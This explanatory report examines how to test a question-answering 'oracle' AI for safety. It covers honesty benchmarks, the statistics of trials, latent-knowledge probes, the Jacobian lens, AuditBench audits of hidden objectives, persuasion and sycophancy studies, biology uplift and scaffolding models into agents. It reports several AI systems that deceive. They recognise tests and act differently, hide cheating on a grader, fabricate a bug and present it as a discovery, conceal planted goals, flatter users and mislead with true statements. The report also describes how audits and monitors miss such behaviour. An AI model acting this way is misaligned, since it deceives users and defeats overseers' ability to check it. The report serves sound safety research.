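One study tested 30 models for honesty on 1,500 examples. Of the ten models whose lying rates it lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6 per cent of cases, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Testing these models' knowledge would therefore have been a poor measure of their honesty.

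The scores date from early 2025 and are somewhat rough. Another language model sorted the answers, and when the researchers checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with it 86.4 per cent of the time. Some prompts also come close to ordering the model to deceive. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of the six kinds of prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. A model that complies may just be obedient, but it still isn't an honest oracle, because its answer depends on something other than the evidence.

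A good score would be harder to interpret. The method assumes that a model reveals its belief when nobody pressures it, so a system that gave the same false answer to every version of a question would count as honest but mistaken. The benchmark also covers only false statements, so a plan that left out a terrible side effect could pass.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Developers usually turn a text predictor into an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers of the kind people prefer. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families before and after such training. On nine collections of text, the assistants were worse than the original models at predicting the next word. They were worse even on conversations with chatbots, and generally remained so after the researchers trained both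 kinds of model further on the same text.

The assistants were much better at predicting their own text. When an assistant continued its own text, its most likely next word had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original predictors. Li and colleagues also had models write 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the assistants' most common sequence of ten tokens (words or parts of words) appeared in 60 of the 100 answers.

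Li and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may be fundamental. To carry out a long plan, an agent has to make its own future behaviour predictable, whereas a predictor has to preserve all the real uncertainty about what comes next. If they are right, a pure predictor would forecast better than an agent of the same size, which would be good news for tool AI. But the experiment doesn't show why the assistants got worse. They might have lost some of what they had learned, and a model can repeat stock phrases without having a goal. These models are also several generations old, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis to test on new models than as a description of them.

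### How many trials are enough

A single lie disproves the claim that an oracle never lies, but a series of honest answers can only put an upper bound on how often it lies. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of questions, its chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

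Ten thousand honest answers show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. To lower that limit to one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. A computer could run one per second and finish in five weeks, but somebody has to decide whether each answer is right. If an expert needed ten minutes for each, checking them all would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 280 years of full-time work. A single failure in *n* trials raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the developers then retrain the network to fix the problem, the result is a new network, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

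The trials also have to be independent. A team might generate three million questions by rewording each of 1,000 originals 3,000 times. If the system responds the same way to every version of a question, the test amounts to only 1,000 trials, and the limit is 0.3 per cent.

Finally, the limit applies only to questions like those in the test. If one question in ten million concerns an irreversible experiment, a random sample of three million questions has about a 74 per cent chance of including none. Testers can write extra questions of this kind, but they can't be sure that these resemble the real ones. A hostile user can also keep rewording a request until he finds the one version in a million that gets past the guardrail.

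### Systems that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish between the two, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

An oracle that recognises most tests can pass a large number of them and still lie in real use. For example, an oracle might lie in response to one in every 1,000 questions it treats as real, but never when it recognises a test. If it mistakes one test question in 1,000 for a real one, it will lie in one test in a million. After 100,000 tests, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will not have lied once, although it lies a thousand times as often in real use.

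*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from developers that support the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that its recent models can distinguish training from deployment. It also found that the model showed awareness of the grader in most long coding exercises at the start of one round of reinforcement learning. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reasoned about how to satisfy the evaluation's grader and tried to hide that they had cheated.

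A system could recognise such a test from its wording, but it may also detect changes in its own processing. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the processing of eight models with dropout or random noise. In one version of the experiment, they showed each model a single sentence and asked whether its processing had been disturbed. When it had not, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most models answered "yes" at least 66 per cent of the time for dropout and at least 95.9 per cent for random noise.

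The researchers checked whether the models were simply favouring disturbed text in their answers without noticing the disturbance. They showed the models two sentences, disturbed one, and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. At the strengths used in the main experiments, the models still got at least 95 per cent of these questions right, so the disturbance was not simply drawing them to one sentence.

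The researchers also compared Olmo 3.1 at successive stages of its training. The original model, trained only to predict text, could already pick out the disturbed sentence more often than chance. Its accuracy was above 95 per cent after each later stage, the last of which was reinforcement learning. Because the ability began before any reinforcement learning, developers can't count on avoiding it by training a system only to predict. Some researchers have tried adding noise to a model's weights to expose deliberate underperformance. If models can detect that kind of noise too, this method may be less useful.

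Testers can make their tests harder to recognise by reusing questions from real users or by asking for forecasts of future events. Forecasting tests need not be worded differently from ordinary requests, because testers can take an answer given to a customer and score it once the outcome is known. Forecasting tests work only for events that people will eventually observe.

Testing can also favour systems that hide their faults. Suppose a company trains 100 oracles, of which ten are honest, 89 lie often enough to get caught, and one lies only when nobody is testing it. If the company rejects every oracle it catches, 11 remain. The chance that a randomly chosen oracle is honest has risen from 10 per cent to 91 per cent, but the chance that it is the hidden liar has also risen, from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. If the company retrains the rejected oracles until they pass, it may produce more hidden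 liars.

### What behaviour can refute and support

Most of the properties a safe oracle needs require that something never happens, so tests can disprove them with one clear failure but can't prove them, however many the oracle passes. Usefulness, however, requires something to happen. If defenders find twice as many intrusions with the tool as without it, that is direct evidence that it helps with that task.

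| Property | Behaviour that would refute it | What a good record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded affordances | The system contacts another computer without permission | Containment in the set-ups that testers tried |
| Disinterest | Its probability for a fact changes when only the consequences of the answer change | No preference about the outcomes that testers varied |
| Honesty and calibration | It contradicts its own neutral answers, or its stated probabilities don't match how often things happen | Reliability on questions that people can check |
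| Selection rule fixed in advance | It announces an answer that the rule would not select | Compliance with the rule, if its estimates are right |
| Disclosure of consequences | It leaves out a serious side effect that testers planted in a plan | Disclosure of side effects that testers can think of |
| Guardrail and access limits | A tester gets a dangerous answer | Resistance to attackers with similar skill and time |
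| Resistance to conversion | Testers build a dangerous agent much more easily with it than without it | Resistance to the methods that testers tried |
| Usefulness | Defenders do no better with it than without it | A real benefit on the tasks tested |

Behavioural tests of calibration work quite well even for rare events, provided there are enough of them. Suppose an oracle gives a probability of one in 10,000 to each of 100,000 independent equipment failures. About ten should happen. If 40 happen, the oracle is almost certainly understating the risk, since a calibrated oracle would see that many less than once in a trillion such tests. But even if an oracle had an excellent record on pumps and aircraft engines, testers would still have to judge whether the same reasoning works for a disaster that has never happened.

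## Inspection of a model's internals

Two oracles can give the same answer to every test question but reach it in different ways, so researchers try to examine the calculations as well as the answers. Developers can record every number that a network calculates, but they find it very hard to work out what the numbers mean.

### What the model knows and what it reports

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the central problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. A network called the predictor receives video from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions for the security system, and predicts what the camera will show next. People choose a sequence for which the diamond looks safe in the predicted video. But some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might leave a fake in the diamond's place or tamper with the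 camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. To predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the camera will stop showing the real room. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a network uses but does not output.

An obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The reporter has access to the predictor's calculations, and it is trained on answers people give in cases simple enough for them to be sure. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would fit these answers. A direct translator reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the video and reports that instead.

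| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm scares the robber off | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber tapes a photograph over the camera | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| The robber tampers with the camera undetectably | Diamond | No | Yes |

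People can label only the first three cases reliably, and both reporters get those right, so their loss is the same. If a forgery fools the labelers even once, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistake.

Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training would find the direct translator, since the predictor already does most of the computation the translator needs. They also examined richer training data and ways of penalising the human simulator, but found a counterexample to each method. By their strict standard, a method fails if they can describe any plausible network for which it would produce the wrong reporter. Such a method could still work on most real networks, but its users couldn't tell from the training record whether it had worked on theirs.

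An oracle trained on people's answers is also a reporter. If it is a human simulator, a government that asks it whether an experiment is safe might only hear the opinion of its own scientists. If researchers solved the problem, they would have direct evidence of honesty, even on questions that nobody can check. They could also find hidden side effects by asking simple questions. For example, someone who hears that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without understanding how the robbery works.

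Inspectors could in principle distinguish the two reporters if they could first find the numbers that represent the diamond's location. They would change those numbers to represent "robber's bag" instead of "pedestal", without changing the predicted video. Only the direct translator would then change its answer.

### Linear probes

The numbers that a network calculates while processing a particular input are its activations. A linear probe is a formula that turns the activations at one stage of processing into a probability:

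*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list with one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The product *w*·*h* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. To build a probe for truth, researchers give the model statements that they have labelled true or false, record *h* for each one, and adjust *w* and *b* to make the logarithmic loss as small as possible, leaving the model itself unchanged. If there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, *w*·*h* + *b* would be 1.5 and the probe's estimated probability of "true" would be 82 per cent. For a deception probe, researchers can label the model's own answers instead, for example after telling it to lie in half of them.

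Developers then choose a threshold for raising an alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more lies. Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers, and the oracle lies once in 10,000 answers. Out of a million answers, the probe would catch 95 of the 100 lies and also flag about 10,000 honest answers. This could still be useful, since people would need to check only about 10,000 answers instead of a million. But researchers can measure these error rates only on lies they know about, and a lie told on instruction may look different inside the network from one that serves a hidden goal.

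A truth probe also has the same weakness as the vault's reporter. If a network represents both "this is true" and "people believe this", the two will agree on almost every statement people can label, so the probe may have picked up either one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) adds that a probe can recover information a network contains but never uses.

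### Turning activations into words

Each probe detects only the concept that its makers chose. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, who work with Anthropic's Claude models, published a method called the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a ranked list of words without any labels. For each layer, or stage of processing, they calculate a table

*J* = average of ∂*g*/∂*h*,

where *h* stands for the activations at that layer and *g* for those at the final layer. Each entry is the average change in one final number when one earlier number increases very slightly. The average covers 1,000 texts and includes effects on words that come later in a text. To read a set of activations, the researchers multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's usual procedure for turning its final layer into words. The words at the top of the list are those that the activations would, across many contexts,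 make the model more likely to say.

The researchers can also change these representations to test whether the model uses them. Given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 49, and the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in the order the model computes them. When the researchers replaced the representation of 21 with that of 63, the model's top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced 42 with 63, it became 70. The model was clearly using 21 and 42 to compute its answer. But replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently took place in a form that the lens can't read.

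*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying experiment. While a model was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The representation behind a model's report can therefore differ from the one that guides its behaviour. According to the commentary, the representations that the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations.

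The lens has still revealed things that a model's text did not. In one session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readings as the model made this decision, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception. If "fake" appeared while an oracle was writing a reassuring answer about an experiment, people would have a strong reason to investigate before running the experiment.

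They would have to find out what "fake" referred to, though. The lens lists words without the relations between them, so "fake" could refer to the answer, the question or a document the model had just read. In another test, the same word apparently meant that the model had recognised an artificial scenario.

Gurnee and colleagues built a score for evaluation awareness from two of the lens's words, "fictional" and "simulation". They compared it with a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that needs more compute, describes activations in sentences and is trained by reconstructing the activations from those descriptions. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 points in a set of conversations. In random pairs of one flagged and one unflagged point, the flagged point has the higher score 85.3 per cent of the time. This measures agreement between the two tools, and autoencoders sometimes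 produce descriptions that the activations don't support.

An AI auditor also used both tools to judge 18 claims about what a model was representing in six conversations. It did about equally well with either tool on four conversations. On a fifth, in which the model gave a wrong answer that happened to earn a reward, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the autoencoder. The verdicts counted as correct came from an earlier study that used autoencoders, so the comparison probably favoured the autoencoder.

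### Audits of models with something to hide

To find out how often audits succeed, researchers need models whose hidden objectives they already know. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed bias was in favor of chocolate in recipes, so the model added chocolate and concealed why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

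Gurnee and colleagues later tried their lens on this model. Even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, "reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words as the model began to answer. Neither word ever appeared there for a similar model without the objective. The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew which words to look for. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and contributed to Dehaene and colleagues' commentary, reproduced the lens's core findings on another company's model. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and to produce both misses and false alarms.

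AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour with either sample conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. In each attempt, an AI investigator questioned a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

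With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It removed the chat format and had the model continue many different pieces of raw text, which was especially revealing for models trained on documents. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, tools that examined activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, success was slightly lower with these tools than with conversation alone.

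Some tools misled the investigator. When researchers altered activations to push a model towards honesty, it often reported faults it didn't have. The investigator then wasted time on false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. A tool for eliciting honest answers therefore needs testing on models without hidden faults as well as models with them. Researchers can't use AuditBench to measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a hidden fault.

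One hidden behaviour resembles the oracle that lies only about being replaced. The model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that examined activations helped the investigator find this. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The tool worked because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, but it depended on traces of the examples that researchers had used to plant the behaviour.

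### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if the written steps are the ones that produce the answer. If an oracle wrote that it would call a valve sound in order to save the project's funding, developers would have strong evidence that it wasn't disinterested, without interpreting any activations.

Nanda gives a good reason to take a model's written reasoning seriously. A network can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces the next word, so it can do better on hard problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. An elaborate plan to mislead people might be too complicated to work out without writing down some of the steps.

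A simple lie might not need any written steps. When an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the model ignored them without comment and reported other invented findings. The lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" while the model was reading the fabricated results. Models can also explain inaccurately how they reached an answer. Dehaene and Naccache cite an earlier study in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with its actual method.

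Nanda expects written reasoning to become less informative as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. Written reasoning is therefore much better for revealing a problem than for ruling one out. The same applies to the statements that the Scientist AI's Explainer would supply with an answer, because the reasons for a network's answer may never appear in words.

### From "no goal found" to "no goal present"

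Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their oracle has a hidden goal. They use an audit that finds 80 per cent of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The chance of a hidden goal is then

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.92,

or about 2.2 per cent. This is a real improvement, but it still leaves about one chance in 46. The table shows how the result depends on the share of hidden goals that the audit finds, including two rates from AuditBench.

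| Share of hidden goals found | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22% (average over all tools on AuditBench's hardest models) | 8.0% |
| 58% (AuditBench's best tool overall) | 4.5% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

The starting figure of 10 per cent is also an assumption. Critics who think that hard questions require goal pursuit might start at 50 per cent. If an audit that detects 80 per cent of hidden goals then found none, the chance that the model had one would still be about 17 per cent. To lower the chance from 10 per cent to one in a million, an audit could miss only about nine hidden goals in a million. Researchers would have to find roughly 330,000 planted goals in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the audit's miss rate was that low.

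Even then, the detection rate might not carry over to goals that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, whereas a goal that arose during ordinary training might be more spread out. Nanda also suspects that a planted objective keeps a model thinking about the subject it was trained on. AuditBench's investigator knew that there was something to find, and many of the planted behaviours were habits, such as flattery, rather than long-range goals. On the other hand, researchers had trained these models to hide their secrets, and a model might not hide a goal that arose by accident. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences, so we can't use 58 per cent as the detection rate for natural goals.

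Auditors may also look in the wrong place. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "trick" and "secretly" appeared in its readings even on an innocent coding request, but there was no signal on prompts unrelated to code, so an auditor who asked only about history would have found nothing. The researchers also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the representations that the lens reads. A clean audit gives no guarantee about what the auditors missed, whereas a compact proof must allow for the worst case in whatever an explanation leaves out.

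Using several methods would help if they failed in different cases. If three independent audits that each detect 80 per cent of hidden goals found nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal would fall from 10 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. But if one hidden goal in five takes a form that none of the three can detect, the chance stays at about 2.2 per cent or above, however often the developers repeat the audits.

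Training can also change what the auditors see. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe its ethical principles when somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" appeared more often in its lens readings even when nobody interrupted. On a test of whether it would admit to fabricating a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the new representations, the score rose to 0.22, so in this case the readings reflected a real change in behaviour. But if developers kept training an oracle until its readings looked honest, they might change only the readings. To keep the lens useful as evidence, they would have to avoid using its results to train the model or to choose between versions of it.

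## Trials with human users

An oracle affects the world mainly through the people who read its answers. Researchers measure this effect with randomised trials, in which chance decides who talks to an AI and who gets something else. If the groups differ afterwards, the AI is probably the reason.

### Changing people's minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about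 eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

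The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Limiting the length of an oracle's answers would therefore reduce its influence, but perhaps only to that of an excellent human debater.

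In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about slow changes in public opinion, although nobody tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. It offers less reassurance about irreversible decisions made soon after a conversation, such as a minister approving an experiment on the same day as reading an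 oracle's answer.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, so their results show how much an oracle with a hidden preference might sway its readers with text alone, but they don't show that a disinterested oracle would sway them. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policies they had no power over, and officials with expert advisers may be harder to persuade.

### Misleading people with true statements

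Restricting an oracle to true statements seems to help a great deal against manipulation, but it can't rule it out, because facts can mislead people too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a language model argue for conspiracy theories. The model became far less effective when they told it to use only accurate information.

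Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. *JANUS* (2026), which tests language models for this kind of distortion, cites earlier studies of how people do it. A speaker can choose which facts to mention, put them in a convenient order or describe the same fact in a different way.

Suppose a government is planning an experiment, and an oracle has records of 50 similar ones, two of which caused explosions. The oracle could report that 48 of the 50 went smoothly, or that two laboratories blew up. Both statements are true, but a minister who reads only the first is probably more likely to approve the experiment. The oracle can't report every fact it has, so it must select some. If it selects them for their effect on the minister's decision, it isn't disinterested, even if every sentence is true. A fixed rule, such as always reporting both the number of failures and the number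 of attempts, would leave it less freedom to choose.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which human and AI persuaders tried to influence how people answered questions. The persuaders rarely paltered, making misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. But they were free to lie, so they had little need to palter. An oracle that had a hidden goal but never stated falsehoods could mislead people only by paltering. Misleading statements were also associated with successful persuasion, and they may be hard to filter out because judges often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

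Some evidence suggests that accurate arguments have an advantage. Costello and colleagues found that large changes of belief were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and that later corrections could reverse the harm. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well, and that people who received more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. Karnofsky's driver can see when a route is bad and ignore it, but people reading about an unfamiliar policy had no such check.

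### Answers that people like to hear

An oracle can also distort its users' judgement without having a goal, if its developers train it on answers that people approve of. This training can make it sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 accounts of personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

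Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People who talked to the flattering model ended up more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, flattering replies had much the same effect on people's judgement whether the researchers attributed them to an AI or to a human.

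The study had no neutral model, so criticism from the disapproving one may account for part of the difference. The researchers also measured the effects immediately after one conversation, so the "dependence" in the title is only a stated intention to return.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks and included a neutral AI. The effects were small. People assigned to the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but spent just as much time with others. They also had a weaker preference for asking friends and family for advice instead of the AI, by 0.37 points. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with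 the sycophantic one.

Effects of this size are far from catastrophic, but they show what a company would select for if it kept whichever version of an oracle its customers liked best. The company might end up with an oracle that told a government its planned experiment was a good idea, even though no engineer wanted this. LawZero's rule against selecting a predictor for the effects of its released answers would forbid this.

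### Help with dangerous biology

Accurate answers can also be dangerous if they teach someone how to make a weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory tasks that represent the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

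Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that chance could easily have hidden a real benefit from the models. If access to the models doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected.

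The researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

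Language models helped novices more when the work was done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. The models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four tests, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better still when they worked alone, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. The study was smaller than the laboratory trial and did not randomly assign all of its participants to groups.

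Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 language models gave beginners a lot of knowledge but much less practical skill. A small effect on undergraduates doesn't imply a small effect on a trained virologist, who already has the manual skill and can also ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Much more capable models have also replaced the ones used in both studies. However, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials and simplified some of the steps, so a real attacker would face obstacles that their participants did not.

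### Dangerous combinations of harmless questions

Much of what the beginners needed to know was ordinary biology, such as how to keep cells alive. A guardrail that assesses each answer separately would be unlikely to block it. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and a beginner has a 60 per cent chance of completing each one, which gives him a 0.6 per cent chance of completing all ten. If an oracle's answer raises his chance on one step to 70 per cent, his overall chance rises only to 0.7 per cent. A guardrail that blocks answers only when they double the chance of harm would release this answer, and would release similar answers about the other nine steps. With all ten answers, his overall chance would be 2.8 per cent, nearly five times what it was without them.

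The guardrail therefore has to assess what a person could do with all the answers together. Bengio and colleagues' limit on the total increase in risk addresses this in principle, but applying it to one attacker requires knowing which answers he received, and he could use several accounts or divide his questions among companies. Zhang and colleagues let their participants switch freely between models from different developers, and nearly 90 per cent of those with access to models reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards. A guardrail that refused every answer that might contribute to a weapon would also block legitimate questions from most biology students.

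Zhang and colleagues also observed that plausible but wrong answers often hinder misuse more than refusals do, because an obvious refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. If they are right, honesty makes a tool AI harder to protect against misuse. An oracle that lied to suspected attackers would sometimes lie to a doctor by mistake, so nobody could fully trust its answers about disease. Developers who want an honest oracle therefore have to rely on refusals and control who can use it.

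### Who should have access

The simplest argument for restricting access is that fewer users means fewer attackers. If one person in ten million would try to start a pandemic, an oracle with 500 million users would have about 50 such people among them. An oracle with 10,000 users would probably have none, even if its developers chose those users at random. Developers can also check the identity and purpose of 10,000 people much more thoroughly than those of 500 million. Zhang and colleagues argue that before offering a model widely, governments and developers should either show that it doesn't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or put much stronger guardrails in place.

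The argument against restricting access is that it gives a few people an advantage over everyone else. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could concentrate influence among large companies, political campaigns and states, whereas cheap, widely available access could help small charities compete with richer rivals. The 10,000 approved users might include very few people who want to start a pandemic but many officials who want to make their own rule permanent. Wide access wouldn't solve the problem completely, because the supplier could still decide which positions its model argues for.

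The best compromise is probably to restrict particular kinds of answer rather than the whole system. Few people need detailed advice on altering viruses, and most of them work in laboratories that a developer could vet. It is harder to restrict answers that would help someone seize political power, because no short list of questions would cover them.

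## What deployed systems show about tools becoming agents

The use claim covers people who build on a tool AI as well as people who ask it questions. Since 2023, many programmers have built on question-answering language models, often by turning them into agents. This history shows how easy the conversion is and how many people want it, although these models aren't the disinterested oracles that LawZero wants to build.

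### From answers to actions

A language model takes in text, returns text and remembers nothing afterwards. A scaffold makes an agent out of it by running a loop. Suppose a programmer wants to repair a program that fails one of its tests. Her scaffold works like this:

1. It sends the model the goal, a list of permitted commands and a record of what has happened so far, and asks which command to run next.
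2. It runs the command that the model names.
3. It adds the result, such as an error message, to the record.
4. It returns to the first step unless the test now passes or the loop has reached its limit.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes an agent, in which the model's output determines what happens next, from a workflow, in which ordinary code carries out fixed steps.

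A scaffold can turn a model into an agent without changing the model. An oracle without preferences would work just as well if the scaffold repeatedly asked it which command was most likely to make a test pass, then ran that command. The goal would come from the scaffold's question. The combined system is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because if a command began to have a different effect, the record of results given to the oracle would change, and so would the next command.

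Better answers also make the loop far more capable. If a task takes 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes it in about 8 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent accuracy it finishes in 61 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent in 95 per cent. Real agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes, so their success depends less strictly on the accuracy of each step. Still, a developer who makes an oracle more accurate only to get better answers also improves every agent built on it.

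### The economic argument for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen predicted that people would turn tool AIs into agents because doing so gives them an advantage. If a human takes up half the time needed for each decision, a faster computer can at most double the speed of the whole process. Humans also introduce errors, as in "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, Branwen writes, teams increasingly won because the human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

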